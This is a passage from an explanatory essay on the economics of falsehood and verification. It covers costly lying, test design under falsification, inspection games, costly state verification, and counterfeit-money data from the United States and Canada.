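Receivers who understand this see a claim of 0.6 and infer 0.5. A sender whose true value is 0.5 ends up with 0.45 after the cost of the lie. Claiming 0.5 would leave the same sender with 0.40, because receivers would infer 0.4. Claiming 0.7 would also leave 0.40, because the bigger lie costs 0.2. Each sender therefore loses about 0.05 to persuade receivers of the truth. Kartik compares this waste to the useless education in Spence's model. A higher lying cost reduces the waste, since the exaggeration is 1/k and the loss from it is 1/(2k).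 At k = 20, each sender loses 0.025.

### What happens at the top of the scale

A sender whose true value is 0.9 would have to claim 1 to stand out from those below, so senders with higher values would have no higher claim to make. Kartik proved that, for this reason, claims on a scale with a maximum cannot reveal every sender's true value, however high the lying cost. The senders with the highest values all make the highest claim, and receivers assume each has the group's average value.

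That average also attracts some senders below 0.9. With k = 10, a sender at about 0.838 is indifferent between claiming 0.938 and claiming 1. If the sender claims 0.938, receivers correctly infer 0.838, and the lie costs 0.05. If the sender claims 1, receivers infer 0.919, the average of everyone from 0.838 up, but the lie costs 0.131. Either way, belief minus cost is 0.788. Senders above this point all claim 1. Receivers overrate the one at 0.85 and underrate the one at 1, who is telling the truth, but they are right on average.

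| Lying cost (k) | Cost of claiming 1 when the truth is 0 | Senders who claim 1 | Exaggeration by those just below them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | none left |
| 2 | 1 | 70% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 32% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 16% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 8% | 0.05 |

When k is 1 or less, everyone claims 1 and receivers learn nothing. Claiming 1 costs the worst sender at most 0.5, and receivers credit anyone who does so with 0.5. Making lies slightly costly can therefore leave receivers no better informed than cheap talk would. As k grows, the group claiming 1 shrinks towards nothing and claims approach the truth, as in the disclosure theory. Kartik shows that both results hold even if senders can stay silent for free, because receivers can treat silence as a sign of the worst sender.

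When talk is free, a sender who wants to be overrated only a little can still convey some information. Kartik uses this milder conflict to study a manager who can either act on a biased expert's report or let the expert decide. Dessein showed in 2002 that letting the expert decide is better when talk is free and the bias is small. In Kartik's example, acting on the report is better at every level of bias once a lie of a given size costs the expert a quarter as much as a decision that misses the expert's ideal by the same distance.

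*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) removes the upper limit on the scale. A forecast of a share price has no maximum, so a sender can always claim a little more, and claims can then reveal everything at any positive lying cost. If truths in the example ran from 0 upwards without limit and k were 0.1, senders far from the bottom would exaggerate by almost 10 and receivers would subtract it. On the scale from 0 to 1, claims would convey nothing at the same lying cost. Claims can therefore convey less on a scale with a maximum, such as a top grade or five stars, than on an open scale, although senders bear higher lying costs on the open scale.

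### Lies that deceive nobody

If receivers decode every claim, it is odd to say that senders deceive them. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lies from deceptive messages and damaging ones. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision.

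By these definitions, the sender at 0.5 who claims 0.6 lies without deceiving anyone. Sobel gives the example of sellers and referees whose inflated praise everyone expects and discounts. If the sender honestly claimed 0.5, the claim would be deceptive, because receivers would infer 0.4. The share of claims that are false is therefore a poor measure of the harm lying does. In Kartik's example, almost every claim is literally false, yet receivers interpret most of them correctly.

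True statements can also deceive. Sobel considers a sender deceptive for revealing only part of the truth when they could have revealed all of it. The US Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive only if it also affects what a reasonable consumer does. Sobel's idea of damage is closer to that standard.

Some receivers do not know how much to subtract from an exaggerated claim. Kartik and colleagues describe a financial analyst who wants investors, on average, to value a share above its true worth. Suppose the share is worth 100, the analyst wants an average valuation of 105, and a quarter of investors believe whatever they read. The analyst says 120, the other investors correctly infer 100, and the average is 105. If only a tenth were credulous, the analyst would have to say 150. The fewer credulous investors there are, the more the analyst exaggerates, and those investors bear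 all the harm. The paper gives this as a reason for regulators to separate research from investment banking, which would protect credulous investors without harming the others.

Receivers also can't recover the truth from a claim when they don't know how costly lying is for the sender. If some applicants exaggerate by 0.1 and others by 0.2, a claim of 0.7 could mean a true value of 0.6 or 0.5. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, credit this point to work by Frankel, Kartik and Ball, in which differences in people's ability to game a score make it less informative about their quality.

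### Setting a pass mark that people will cheat to reach

Receivers often ask for evidence instead of a bare claim, but senders can fake evidence too, at a cost. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies how two people share a risk when one of them can falsify the outcome. Take a farmer who hands over part of each harvest to an insurer in return for support in bad years. If hiding a bushel costs the farmer 0.4 of a bushel, the insurer can take at most 0.4 of each extra bushel before hiding becomes worthwhile. Full insurance would require the farmer to hand over every extra bushel, so a low cost of falsehood limits how much risk the two can share. Lacker and Weinberg found that under the best contract that prevents falsification, the payment is flat for low outcomes and rises by less than one for one above them, but that a contract under which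 people do falsify is sometimes better still.

That finding conflicts with the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. According to this principle, a designer who can achieve an outcome with any set of rules can also achieve it with rules under which everyone reports truthfully. The principle can fail when lying has a moderate cost, and Perez-Richet and Skreta worked out the best test for such a case.

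Their main example is a regulator who tests cars for emissions, while manufacturers may use software that makes a car run cleaner during the test. The regulator wants to approve cars that score 0 or more, and true scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and faking a score d points too high costs 2d/(1 + d). If the regulator sets the pass mark at 0, every manufacturer whose car scores above −1 can profitably fake a pass, and a third of approved cars fall short of the standard. If the pass mark is 1, faking is worthwhile only for cars that truly score 0 or more, so all the cars that meet the standard pass and no others do.

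This works because cars with true scores between 0 and 1 pass by cheating, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call productive falsification. The manufacturers pay for the regulator's accuracy, and those who cheat spend 0.61 on average, well over half of what approval is worth to them. A scrupulous manufacturer whose car scores 0.5 would refuse to cheat, so the car would fail even though it is clean enough. The model leaves out such manufacturers because it assumes that faking costs the same for all manufacturers whose cars have the same true score, and that the regulator knows this cost.

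The test works less well when faking costs less. If the cost falls to 1.3d/(1 + d), a manufacturer at 0 can fake even the highest possible score for 0.87. The regulator should then set the mark at 2 and let some cars that miss the standard pass by lottery, with a 13 per cent chance just below 0 and none below about −1.3. A manufacturer just short of the standard gains nothing by cheating, because certain approval at a cost of 0.87 is worth the same as a 13 per cent chance of approval at no cost. If the cost falls to d/(1 + d), the regulator must also turn away a fifth of the cars that meet the standard. When faking is free, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect the faking.

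These results require faking to have economies of scale, meaning that one big fake costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. Kartik's lying cost breaks this condition, since small lies cost almost nothing. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary draft, extends the approach to such costs. Examples include families who give false addresses to get into good schools and doctors who escalate treatment to move patients up transplant lists. The draft gives conditions under which an authority can rely on submitted scores alone, without also asking applicants about their needs or abilities. The best rule may still call for some applicants to falsify their scores.

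A strict pass mark suits cases in which applicants fake, but not those in which they improve. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, compare these cases when applicants must meet two criteria. Separate tests are easier to pass than simultaneous ones because a bank, for example, can buy liquid assets before a liquidity test and sell them before a leverage test. When applicants only fake, they find that the best policy is to set both marks above the true criteria and hold the tests one after the other in a fixed order. The strict marks keep out unqualified applicants, and the separate tests let more qualified ones through. When applicants really improve, the marks should match the true criteria and the tests should take place together, because anyone who passes both is then qualified.

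### Probation when bad workers can imitate good ones

Employers can also spread their checking over time. In *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), Cetemen and Dilmé model an employer who can confirm a worker, dismiss them or extend their probation, and chooses how hard to look for proof of good work or of shirking. Good workers always work hard, while bad workers shirk unless they benefit more from imitating good ones. When bad workers do imitate good ones, the employer learns nothing from the tests.

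The threat of imitation therefore limits how hard the employer can test. Suppose confirmation is worth 1 to the worker, dismissal is worth −1, and imitation costs a bad worker 1.6 a year. If the employer looks equally hard for both kinds of proof, each can arrive at a rate of at most 0.8 a year, so the average wait for a result is at least 15 months. More frequent tests would make imitation worthwhile. If a good worker is worth 1 to the employer, a bad one −1, and probation costs 0.25 a year, probation is worthwhile only when imitation costs more than 1 a year. Below that, the employer immediately confirms or dismisses each worker on first impressions. Extra testing is free in this model apart from the cost of waiting, so the cost of falsehood limits how much the employer tests.

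When imitation costs 1.6 a year, an employer who doubts a worker looks only for failures, and one who is confident in the worker looks only for successes. A worker who expects dismissal has little to lose by failing a test, so the employer can look hard for failures without provoking imitation. Probation in this equilibrium ends in the right decision after a delay, while an immediate decision risks a mistake. Who waits longer depends on the test, since looking for successes confirms good workers sooner and keeps bad ones waiting.

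Cetemen and Dilmé assume that the employer always confirms a worker who passes and dismisses one who fails, as in some formal probation schemes, and that the employer cannot commit to a testing plan. As a result, the employer tests less intensely as probation goes on. An employer who could commit would test at the same intensity throughout, and might withhold confirmation even when almost certain that the worker was good.

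## Inspection: how the cost of checking sets the rate of falsehood

In the opening section, the receiver weighed the cost of a check against a fixed risk that the claim was false. But senders decide whether to lie partly by guessing how often receivers check. The inspection game, which social scientists apply to policing, tax audits and workplace supervision, models how each side responds to the other.

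A sender who lies gains g if the receiver doesn't check and loses F if the receiver does. An honest sender gains and loses nothing. The receiver can pay c for a check that always reveals the truth, and loses L by acting on a false claim. Let g = 10, F = 40, c = 5 and L = 100.

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which some claims are false and receivers check some of them. If receivers always checked, nobody would lie and there would be no reason to keep paying for checks, but if they never checked, everyone would lie and a check would be well worth its cost.

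Let q be the share of claims that receivers check. A lie earns (1 − q)g − qF on average, which is zero when q = g/(g + F), or 10/50 = 20 per cent. If receivers checked more often, no sender would lie, and if they checked less often, every sender would. Let x be the false-claim rate. A check costs c and an unchecked claim costs xL on average, so receivers are indifferent when x = c/L, or 5 per cent. The equilibrium requires only that one claim in twenty is false and that receivers check one in five, so no individual has to choose at random.

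| Case | Claims checked | False-claim rate | Undetected lies per 100 claims | Receiver's average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 40, c = 5 | 20% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| F doubled to 80 | 11% | 5% | 4.4 | 5 |
| c halved to 2.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 2 | 2.5 |

Doubling the penalty leaves the false-claim rate at 5 per cent, but receivers accept 89 per cent of claims unchecked instead of 80 per cent. Receivers don't gain, because they save 0.44 per claim on checks but lose the same amount to additional undetected lies. Halving the cost of a check halves the rate of lying, although receivers check no more often than before.

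In the opening section, lowering the cost of checking made trust rarer because senders' honesty was fixed. Here it makes senders more honest and leaves the amount of trust unchanged. How often receivers trust depends on the liar's gain and penalty, while how often senders lie depends on the receiver's checking cost and possible loss. Neither depends on the ratio of the penalty to the cost of a check.

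These results hold only if there are enough potential liars. If only 3 per cent of senders would lie when sure that nobody was checking, a check would not be worth its cost of 5, so nobody would check and all 3 per cent would lie.

### Why the penalty drops out

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) to criticize the economics of crime, which had followed a 1968 paper by Gary Becker in treating the risk of getting caught as something like the chance of rain. Police respond to how many people speed, so a driver can't take the risk of being caught as given, the way someone without an umbrella can take the forecast as given. Tsebelis called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe had to start planning for other people once he saw a footprint.

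If a legislature raises the fine for speeding, drivers slow down at first. The police then find fewer offenders and patrol less, so speeding becomes worthwhile again. Speeding eventually returns to its old level, with fewer patrols. It settles where the police are indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling, and the fine does not change that level because the police do not pay it. Tsebelis showed that rewards for obeying the law have the same effect. He concluded that to reduce offending, governments have to change the monitoring agency's incentives.

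As evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support because legislators, as he noted, tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, and that could hide a real deterrent effect.

The penalty does affect lying if the receiver collects it. The receiver then gains F by catching a liar, as well as avoiding the loss L, so the false-claim rate is c/(L + F). That is 3.6 per cent with a penalty of 40 and 2.8 per cent with a penalty of 80. A bonus that the receiver pays to senders who pass a check raises the rate, because it makes checking more expensive. With a bonus of 10 and no fine for the receiver to collect, the rate would be 13.6 per cent. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) makes the same predictions about fines and bonuses, and reports a laboratory experiment in which fines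 deterred people from breaking the rules.

Raising a penalty can make an offence more common when the offence takes two people. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, adds a corrupt official to the inspection game. Inspectors have to check just often enough to leave the official undecided about delivering the favour, so the checking rate depends on the official's penalty and not on the briber's. Checks therefore do not fall to offset a higher penalty for the briber, and people keep offering bribes only if officials deliver the favour more often. Fewer people offer bribes, but completed deals become more common. A higher penalty on officials for delivering the favour reduces completed deals.

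### An inspector who keeps checking

Tsebelis also considered police who choose a patrol rate first and let the public respond. If the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, offending stops and they will want to cut patrols, so he concluded that only the equilibrium rate can last. His conclusion assumes that the police can change the rate later. By contrast, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

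If a receiver commits to checking 21 per cent of claims, liars lose an average of 0.5 per lie, so lying stops. The checks cost 1.05 per claim, compared with the 5 per claim that receivers lose without commitment. Commitment also makes penalties useful again, because with a penalty of 80, checking 12 per cent of claims is enough, at a cost of 0.6 per claim. Spengler summarises Becker's advice as combining the maximum penalty with the minimum of detection.

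An inspector who commits to checking must pay for checks that find nothing. Once nobody lies, cancelling any one check saves money and seems to do no harm, which is why the probationary employer in the previous section tested less and less. Fixed rules can solve this problem, such as the requirement in Basle-City to inspect every car every three years, whether or not anyone suspected a defect.

An inspector who deals with the public for a long time may not need such a rule. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models one such inspector facing a population of would-be offenders who are short-sighted and not fully rational. The inspector can take into account the lies that today's checks will prevent later. In the example above, skipping one round of checks saves 1.05 per claim, but if senders noticed and returned to the no-commitment equilibrium, the receiver would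 lose an extra 3.95 per claim in every later round. This reasoning applies to a tax office but not to someone buying one second-hand car.

Tax offices rely on staff, however, who have their own incentives. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models delegated monitoring, in which an authority sees how many offenders its agent catches but not how hard the agent looks. If the agent catches nine offenders in a population of 100, it may have checked ten people when 90 per cent offend, or 90 people when 10 per cent offend. The authority cannot tell which happened, so an agent who dislikes checking will do less of it. Raising the punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it lowers the highest checking rate that the authority can get the agent to choose.

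### Simulations and experiments

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) examines whether penalties affect crime in populations that learn by imitation. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in an endless cycle, and the crime rate averaged over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate, whatever the penalty. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates either crime or honesty, and the lost behavior can't return because people learn only by copying others.

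A simulation of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors ran each combination of settings 100,000 times. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely more than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when the penalty was in between.

The effect of large penalties depends on how the model represents imitation. The chance that someone switches strategy is the difference in payoff divided by the largest gain that anyone could make by switching. When crime is worth 5 and the penalty is 100, a criminal who has just been penalised is certain to copy a law-abiding citizen, but an inspector switches at most 3 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 10, the inspector switches at most 60 per cent of the time. Heavy penalties therefore work in the model largely by making inspectors slow to stop checking after crime falls, which has much the same effect as commitment.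 Real inspectors may not learn more slowly when fines go up.

Laboratory tests can vary the penalty directly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, recruited 196 people in Leipzig for 30 rounds each. Participants earned money in a quiz and then became either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief.

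A caught thief lost 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. Half of the sessions began with the low penalty and half with the high one. Theory predicts that raising the penalty leaves theft at 50 per cent and reduces inspection from 83 to 20 per cent. The ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for each round.

| Penalty | Rate | Theory | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
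|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Theft | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| 6 | Inspection | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| 25 | Theft | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| 25 | Inspection | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was higher, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than the theory implies. Theft fell by more than inspection did. Many participants were not maximising their earnings. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, thieves lost an average of 3 to 5 points by stealing under the high penalty, yet over a third of potential thieves still stole.

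Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half random. They concluded that penalties deter crime because people do not fully work out how inspectors will respond. Participants had only 15 rounds at each penalty, so the experiment is better evidence of how people first respond to a new penalty than of how they eventually behave.

### Checking only the defaults

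Receivers can also save on checks by choosing which claims to examine. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied this problem for investors, in a model he called costly state verification. Suppose an entrepreneur needs 56 for a project that will return anything from 0 to 200, with every amount equally likely. Only the entrepreneur sees the return, but the investor can verify it for 20. If verification were impossible, the entrepreneur would always report zero, so nobody would invest. If the investor verified every report, the average return of 100 would cover 56 for the investor and 20 for the check, leaving the entrepreneur 24.

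The investor can do better by accepting some reports unchecked. These reports must all require the same payment, or the entrepreneur would always make the one with the lowest payment. The investor therefore asks for a fixed sum and checks only when the entrepreneur reports being unable to pay it. After a check, the investor should take everything the project has produced, because recovering more from failed projects allows a lower fixed sum and therefore fewer checks.

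An ordinary debt contract sets a fixed repayment and lets the lender take what is left if the borrower cannot pay. In the example the fixed sum is 80, and the entrepreneur defaults 40 per cent of the time. Checks cost 8 on average instead of 20, and the entrepreneur keeps 36. If the investor took only half of the return after a default, no fixed sum would cover the 56.

The cost of checking leads to a debt contract, in which the payment rises with the return when returns are low and is flat when they are high. The cost of falsehood leads to the opposite shape, which Lacker and Weinberg found best at preventing falsification.

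Townsend's investor also has to commit to checking low reports. A borrower who expects a check and reports a return of 30 is telling the truth, so the investor would rather take the 30 than spend 20 confirming it. But if investors did that, borrowers with plenty of money would report 30 as well. Bankruptcy procedures help investors keep the commitment by routinely establishing what a defaulting firm owns. The result also assumes that the investor checks a given report either always or never. Checking some defaults at random can be cheaper, and debt may not be the best contract if there are several investors or several risky projects.

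### Choosing whom to check

When several people want the same thing, the receiver has to decide whose claim to check. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman solved a version of this problem in 2014. Suppose a dean has one post to give to department A or department B. Only the department itself knows how valuable the post would be there, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each department wants the post whatever its value. The dean cannot charge for the post but can check a department's claim at a cost of 8.

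The best rule favours one department, say A. If B claims less than 40, A gets the post without a check. Otherwise the dean checks the department with the higher claim and awards it the post if the claim is true. Neither department gains by exaggerating, because B never wins without a check and A wins unchecked only when B's claim is low. The threshold is 40 because the dean does equally well with or without a check when B's claim is 40. An unchecked A is then worth 50 on average, and the better department is worth 58 on average, less 8 for the check.

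This rule gives the dean an average of 60.8 after the cost of checks, compared with 58.7 from always checking the higher claim and 50 from awarding the post without checking. If the two departments differ only in how much their claims cost to check, the dean should favour the one whose claims cost more. That department therefore benefits from being hard to check, even though the dean never takes its claims on trust.

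When the facts behind a claim can change, the checker must also decide when to check again. In the US, patients waiting for a liver get priority according to a score based on laboratory results. Transplant centres must update the score every seven days for the sickest patients and as little as once a year for others. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes a 2021 study of the records by Gordon and colleagues, which found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but waited until the deadline to report changes that lowered it.

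In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model, agents cannot fake results, but they can take tests that nobody asked for and hide bad news. An authority that sees no new report cannot tell whether the agent took no test or is hiding one. They found that when agents might do this, the authority should ask for new evidence after reports that favour the agent. A patient with a high score has no reason to volunteer better results, whereas one with a low score has good reason to volunteer worse ones. The seven-day rule for the sickest patients is consistent with this.

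### When nobody lies, nobody checks

If receivers cannot commit in advance to checking, they will stop once false claims become rare enough. If the false-claim rate in the first example fell to 2 per cent, a check costing 5 would prevent an average loss of only 2. Receivers would stop checking, and liars would gain 10 at no risk until the rate returned to 5 per cent. Complete honesty can therefore last only if something other than checking sustains it.

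Ishikawa and Fontanari found an extreme version of this when inspectors were very few compared with citizens. Inspection cost 1 and catching a criminal earned 4, so inspection was worthwhile only if more than a quarter of citizens were criminals. When crime started well below that level, inspectors gave up checking before crime had time to grow. With no inspectors left to copy, crime took over. When crime started above a quarter, inspection spread and crime died out. Penalties made no difference in the limiting case.

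Checking also declines when people can rely on the checks of others. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued this about financial markets in 1980. Traders who pay for research move a share's price towards its true worth by trading, and everyone else can see the price for free. If prices already reflected everything research could discover, nobody would pay for research, and its findings could not reach prices. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough to reward those who do research, and they are less accurate when research costs more.

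The inspection game gives a similar result if ten people receive the same claim and a check by any of them warns the rest, as readers may hope when they pass on a news story. Suppose a liar still gains 10 if nobody checks and loses 40 if anyone does. Lying is no longer profitable once there is a 20 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will check, so each needs to check only about 2 per cent of the time. Each person's check is worth less to them because there is an 18 per cent chance that someone else will check, and the false-claim rate therefore rises from 5 to 6.1 per cent.

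Penalties now have some effect, because a higher penalty reduces the number of checks needed and gives each person less reason to leave checking to others. Doubling the penalty to 80 reduces the false-claim rate to 5.6 per cent. Sharing the cost of checks would reduce the rate far more, to 0.5 per cent, because someone who checked on behalf of all ten would weigh the same cost of 5 against a loss of 1,000.

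## Counterfeit money: a market where both costs can be observed

Banknotes are an unusually good test of these ideas because police forces and central banks count the fakes. A forger falsely claims that a central bank issued a note, and anyone who takes the note in payment has to decide how closely to look. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models counterfeiting and compares the results with American and Canadian records. Unlike the liars in the simple inspection game, the forgers in this model choose how good a fake to make. Users choose how hard to look, not only whether to look, and a user who misses a fake may pass it on without knowing.

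### Forgers against users, and users against each other

In what Quercioli and Smith call the cat-and-mouse game, forgers try to fool the people who take their notes. A better fake costs more to make and fools more people. If a fake is twice as good, users have to put in twice the effort for the same chance of spotting it. Anyone can take up forgery, so newcomers enter until it no longer pays. This free-entry condition is:

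notes printed × face value × share that pass = cost of quality + expected penalty

If users looked less closely at their money, more fakes would pass and more forgers would enter the market, while closer checking would make forgers give up. Free entry therefore fixes how likely users are to spot a fake, regardless of how many fakes are in circulation.

In the hot-potato game, users try not to be left holding a fake. Someone who accepts a fake loses its face value only if they fail to notice it and the next person or bank catches it. How closely a user should check notes therefore depends on how closely everyone else checks them. If nobody else checked, a fake would buy as much as a genuine note, and checking would be pointless. Knowingly passing on a fake is a crime in the United States, and Quercioli and Smith assume that nobody does it.

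Central banks deliberately do not refund counterfeit notes, so the holder bears the loss. According to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), all of them have concluded that refunds would encourage counterfeiting. In the model, a full refund would remove users' only reason to check their notes.

A user keeps looking harder until a little more scrutiny costs as much as it saves. The saving is larger when fakes are common, when others are likely to discover a fake later, and when the note is worth more. Setting the cost equal to the saving gives the central formula:

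counterfeiting rate = marginal verification cost / (discovery rate × denomination)

The counterfeiting rate is the share of notes offered in payment that are fake, which makes it the false-claim rate for money. The marginal verification cost is the extra effort needed for a slightly better chance of spotting a fake. The discovery rate is the chance that the next person or bank catches a fake.

### A worked example

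Suppose a forger expects to print 2 notes and pay a penalty of 10, and that making fakes of quality q costs q². To spot such a fake with probability v, a user has to spend effort worth q × v². The holder of a note takes it to a bank a quarter of the time and otherwise offers it to another user. The bank catches 80 per cent of fakes, so the discovery rate is 0.2 + 0.75v.

For a note with face value D, free entry requires 2D(1 − v) = q² + 10. The forger's most profitable quality satisfies q² = Dv/2. Together, these give v = 0.8 − 4/D.

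For a note of 20, users spot 60 per cent of fakes and q is about 2.45. A forger earns 2 × 20 × 0.4 = 16, which just covers 6 for quality and 10 for the penalty. Raising a user's chance of spotting a fake by one percentage point costs the user another 0.029 and saves 0.01 × 0.65 × 20, or 0.13, times the counterfeiting rate. The cost and the saving are equal when 23 per cent of notes are fake.

| Face value | Quality of fakes | User's effort per note | Fakes a user spots | Discovery rate | Counterfeiting rate |
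|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 13% | 30% | 9% |
| 20 | 2.45 | 0.88 | 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 100 | 6.16 | 3.56 | 76% | 77% | 12% |

These rates are more than a thousand times higher than real ones, but the pattern matters more than the level. Nobody forges notes worth less than 5, because even if both fakes passed, the forger would not recover the penalty. Users can accept such notes without checking them. Just above 5, forgery barely pays, so users need to look only a little, and a few fakes are enough to make that worthwhile. At 100, users look very closely, but missing a fake costs them so much that a counterfeit rate of 12 per cent is enough to keep them looking. The rate is highest in between, at nearly 24 per cent for notes of 13 or 14.

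### Penalties, cheaper checking and cheaper forgery

Theorem 2 of the paper shows what happens when costs change. The table applies each change to the note of 20.

| Change | Quality of fakes | User's effort per note | Fakes a user spots | Counterfeiting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45 | 0.88 | 60% | 23% |
| Penalty doubled to 20 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 40% | 16% |
| Checking costs halved | 2.45 | 0.44 | 60% | 11% |
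| Cost of quality halved | 3.46 | 1.25 | 60% | 32% |

Raising the penalty reduces counterfeiting and lets people trust money more, whereas in the simple inspection game it left the false-claim rate unchanged. The results differ because every check cost the same in that game, while here each additional bit of scrutiny costs more than the last. When a higher penalty discourages forgers, users relax from spotting 60 per cent of fakes to spotting 40 per cent. At that level a little more scrutiny adds little cost, so it takes fewer fakes to keep users looking. The fall in the discovery rate, from 65 to 50 per cent, offsets part of this effect, because users have less to fear from a fake when others are more likely to miss it.

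Lowering the cost of checking also reduces counterfeiting. Quercioli and Smith conclude that forgers then make worse fakes and users spot a larger share of them. Neither happens in the example, because halving the cost of every level of scrutiny doesn't change the quality the forger chooses. The only benefits there are less effort and fewer fakes.

Cheaper forgery has the opposite effect. Forgers make more and better fakes, and users have to work harder to detect them. Whether users also spot a smaller share of the fakes depends on which forgery costs fall most.

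Fung and Shao (2011), in *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*, reach the opposite result, that more expensive checking leads to fewer fakes in equilibrium. Their sellers can stay out of the market, and when checking becomes more expensive, a seller stays only if more of the buyers carry genuine money. The results differ because Quercioli and Smith's users always trade and can only decide how carefully to check, which is closer to the position of a shop that cannot afford to refuse cash.

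### What the American records reveal

The US Secret Service collects all the fake money found in the country. It records seized notes, which police confiscate before they enter circulation, separately from passed notes, which are found later and leave somebody with a loss. Quercioli and Smith's data cover 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed notes from 1995 to 2004, along with totals for other years.

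Their model turns these counts into estimates of both costs. Under free entry, the average cost of a fake, including the expected penalty, equals its face value times the share of fakes that pass. For American notes, this is at most $3.37 for a fake $5, $9.30 for a fake $20 and $35.70 for a fake $100. A deputy governor of the Bank of Canada told them that these were realistic street prices. For users, the marginal verification cost equals face value times the chance of finding a fake in any one transaction. This cost is highest for the $100 note, at about a quarter of a cent. Both costs are inferred from the model, but they suggest that very little effort by each user is enough to keep fakes rare.

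A $100 note is worth twenty times as much as a $5 note. If fakes of the two cost the same to make, free entry would require a fake $100 to pass one-twentieth as often as a fake $5. In fact it passes about half as often, which implies forgers spend far more on it. Consistent with this, Judson and Porter found in 2003 that 74 per cent of the counterfeit $100 notes that had been passed were high-quality fakes, compared with 19 per cent of $50 notes and under 3 per cent of smaller ones. The best known fake, the "Supernote", was a $100 note that North Korea printed on bleached $1 notes.

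Passed fakes also follow much of the hump shape in the example. Between 1990 and 2007, Americans found about 2 fake $1 notes a year for every million genuine ones. The rate was 19 per million for the $5 note and 72 for the $20. It did not fall for the largest American note, the $100, where it was 81. Euro notes come in higher denominations, and the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200.

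A less obvious test uses the fakes that Federal Reserve Banks find among notes sent in by commercial banks. The share of fakes that the Federal Reserve finds falls steadily from the $1 to the $50 note, even though fake small notes are the crudest and should be the easiest for the public to catch. In the model, this happens because people hardly look at small notes. The pattern breaks at $100, perhaps because commercial banks are worse at catching the best fakes.

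*Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) gives more recent evidence of inattention. Nearly 90 per cent of passed counterfeits in denominations of $20 or less are of low quality, usually made on an inkjet printer or copier, and anyone with a little training could spot them. But some fakes are accepted knowingly, because some shops tell staff to take notes they believe are fake when an argument at the till might cost the shop more than the note.

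### The arrival of digital printing

From 1970 to 1985, police seized about 90 per cent of fake American money before it reached the public, but from 2000 to 2007 they seized only about 20 per cent. The ratio of seized to passed fakes fell by 80 per cent for the $5, $10 and $20 notes between 1995 and 1998.

Counterfeiters took up scanners and colour printers in those years. Excluding fakes from Colombia, digital methods accounted for 14 per cent of passed $20 fakes in 1995, 88 per cent in 1998 and over 98 per cent in 2004. The share was lower for $100 notes, at 55 per cent in 2004, as one would expect if forgers take more trouble over valuable notes.

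Quercioli and Smith attribute both the fall in seizures and the rise in passed fakes, up about 75 per cent relative to circulation since 1970, to cheaper forgery. The timing supports this, but their proof that passed fakes must rise does not cover the case in which the share seized falls. In the model, that share falls only if users spot a smaller share of fakes, while the proof covers cases in which users spot at least as large a share as before. The two trends can still occur together. If the cost of quality in the worked example had been q³ and fell to q², the share of fakes that users spot would drop from 64 to 60 per cent and passed fakes would rise from 10 to 15 per cent of notes.

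The crudeness of the small fakes is also hard to reconcile with Theorem 2, in which forgers respond to cheaper production by making better fakes. Desktop printers seem to have made passable fakes much cheaper to produce without doing the same for convincing ones, so the change was probably not the general fall in costs that the theorem describes.

### Canada's coloured notes

Between 1970 and 1976 Canada introduced a series of multicoloured notes, one denomination at a time. Passed counterfeits of each denomination then fell 98 or 99 per cent from their peak, except for the $100 note, where the fall was 93 per cent. Measuring from the worst year makes any decline look larger, but luck is unlikely to explain five such large declines on different dates.

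Colour made forgery more expensive, because few forgers could print it, and gave users a feature they could check at a glance. Quercioli and Smith mention both effects but explain the collapse mainly by the forgers' costs. The episode supports the idea that the two costs matter together, but it cannot show how much each contributed, because both changed at the same time.

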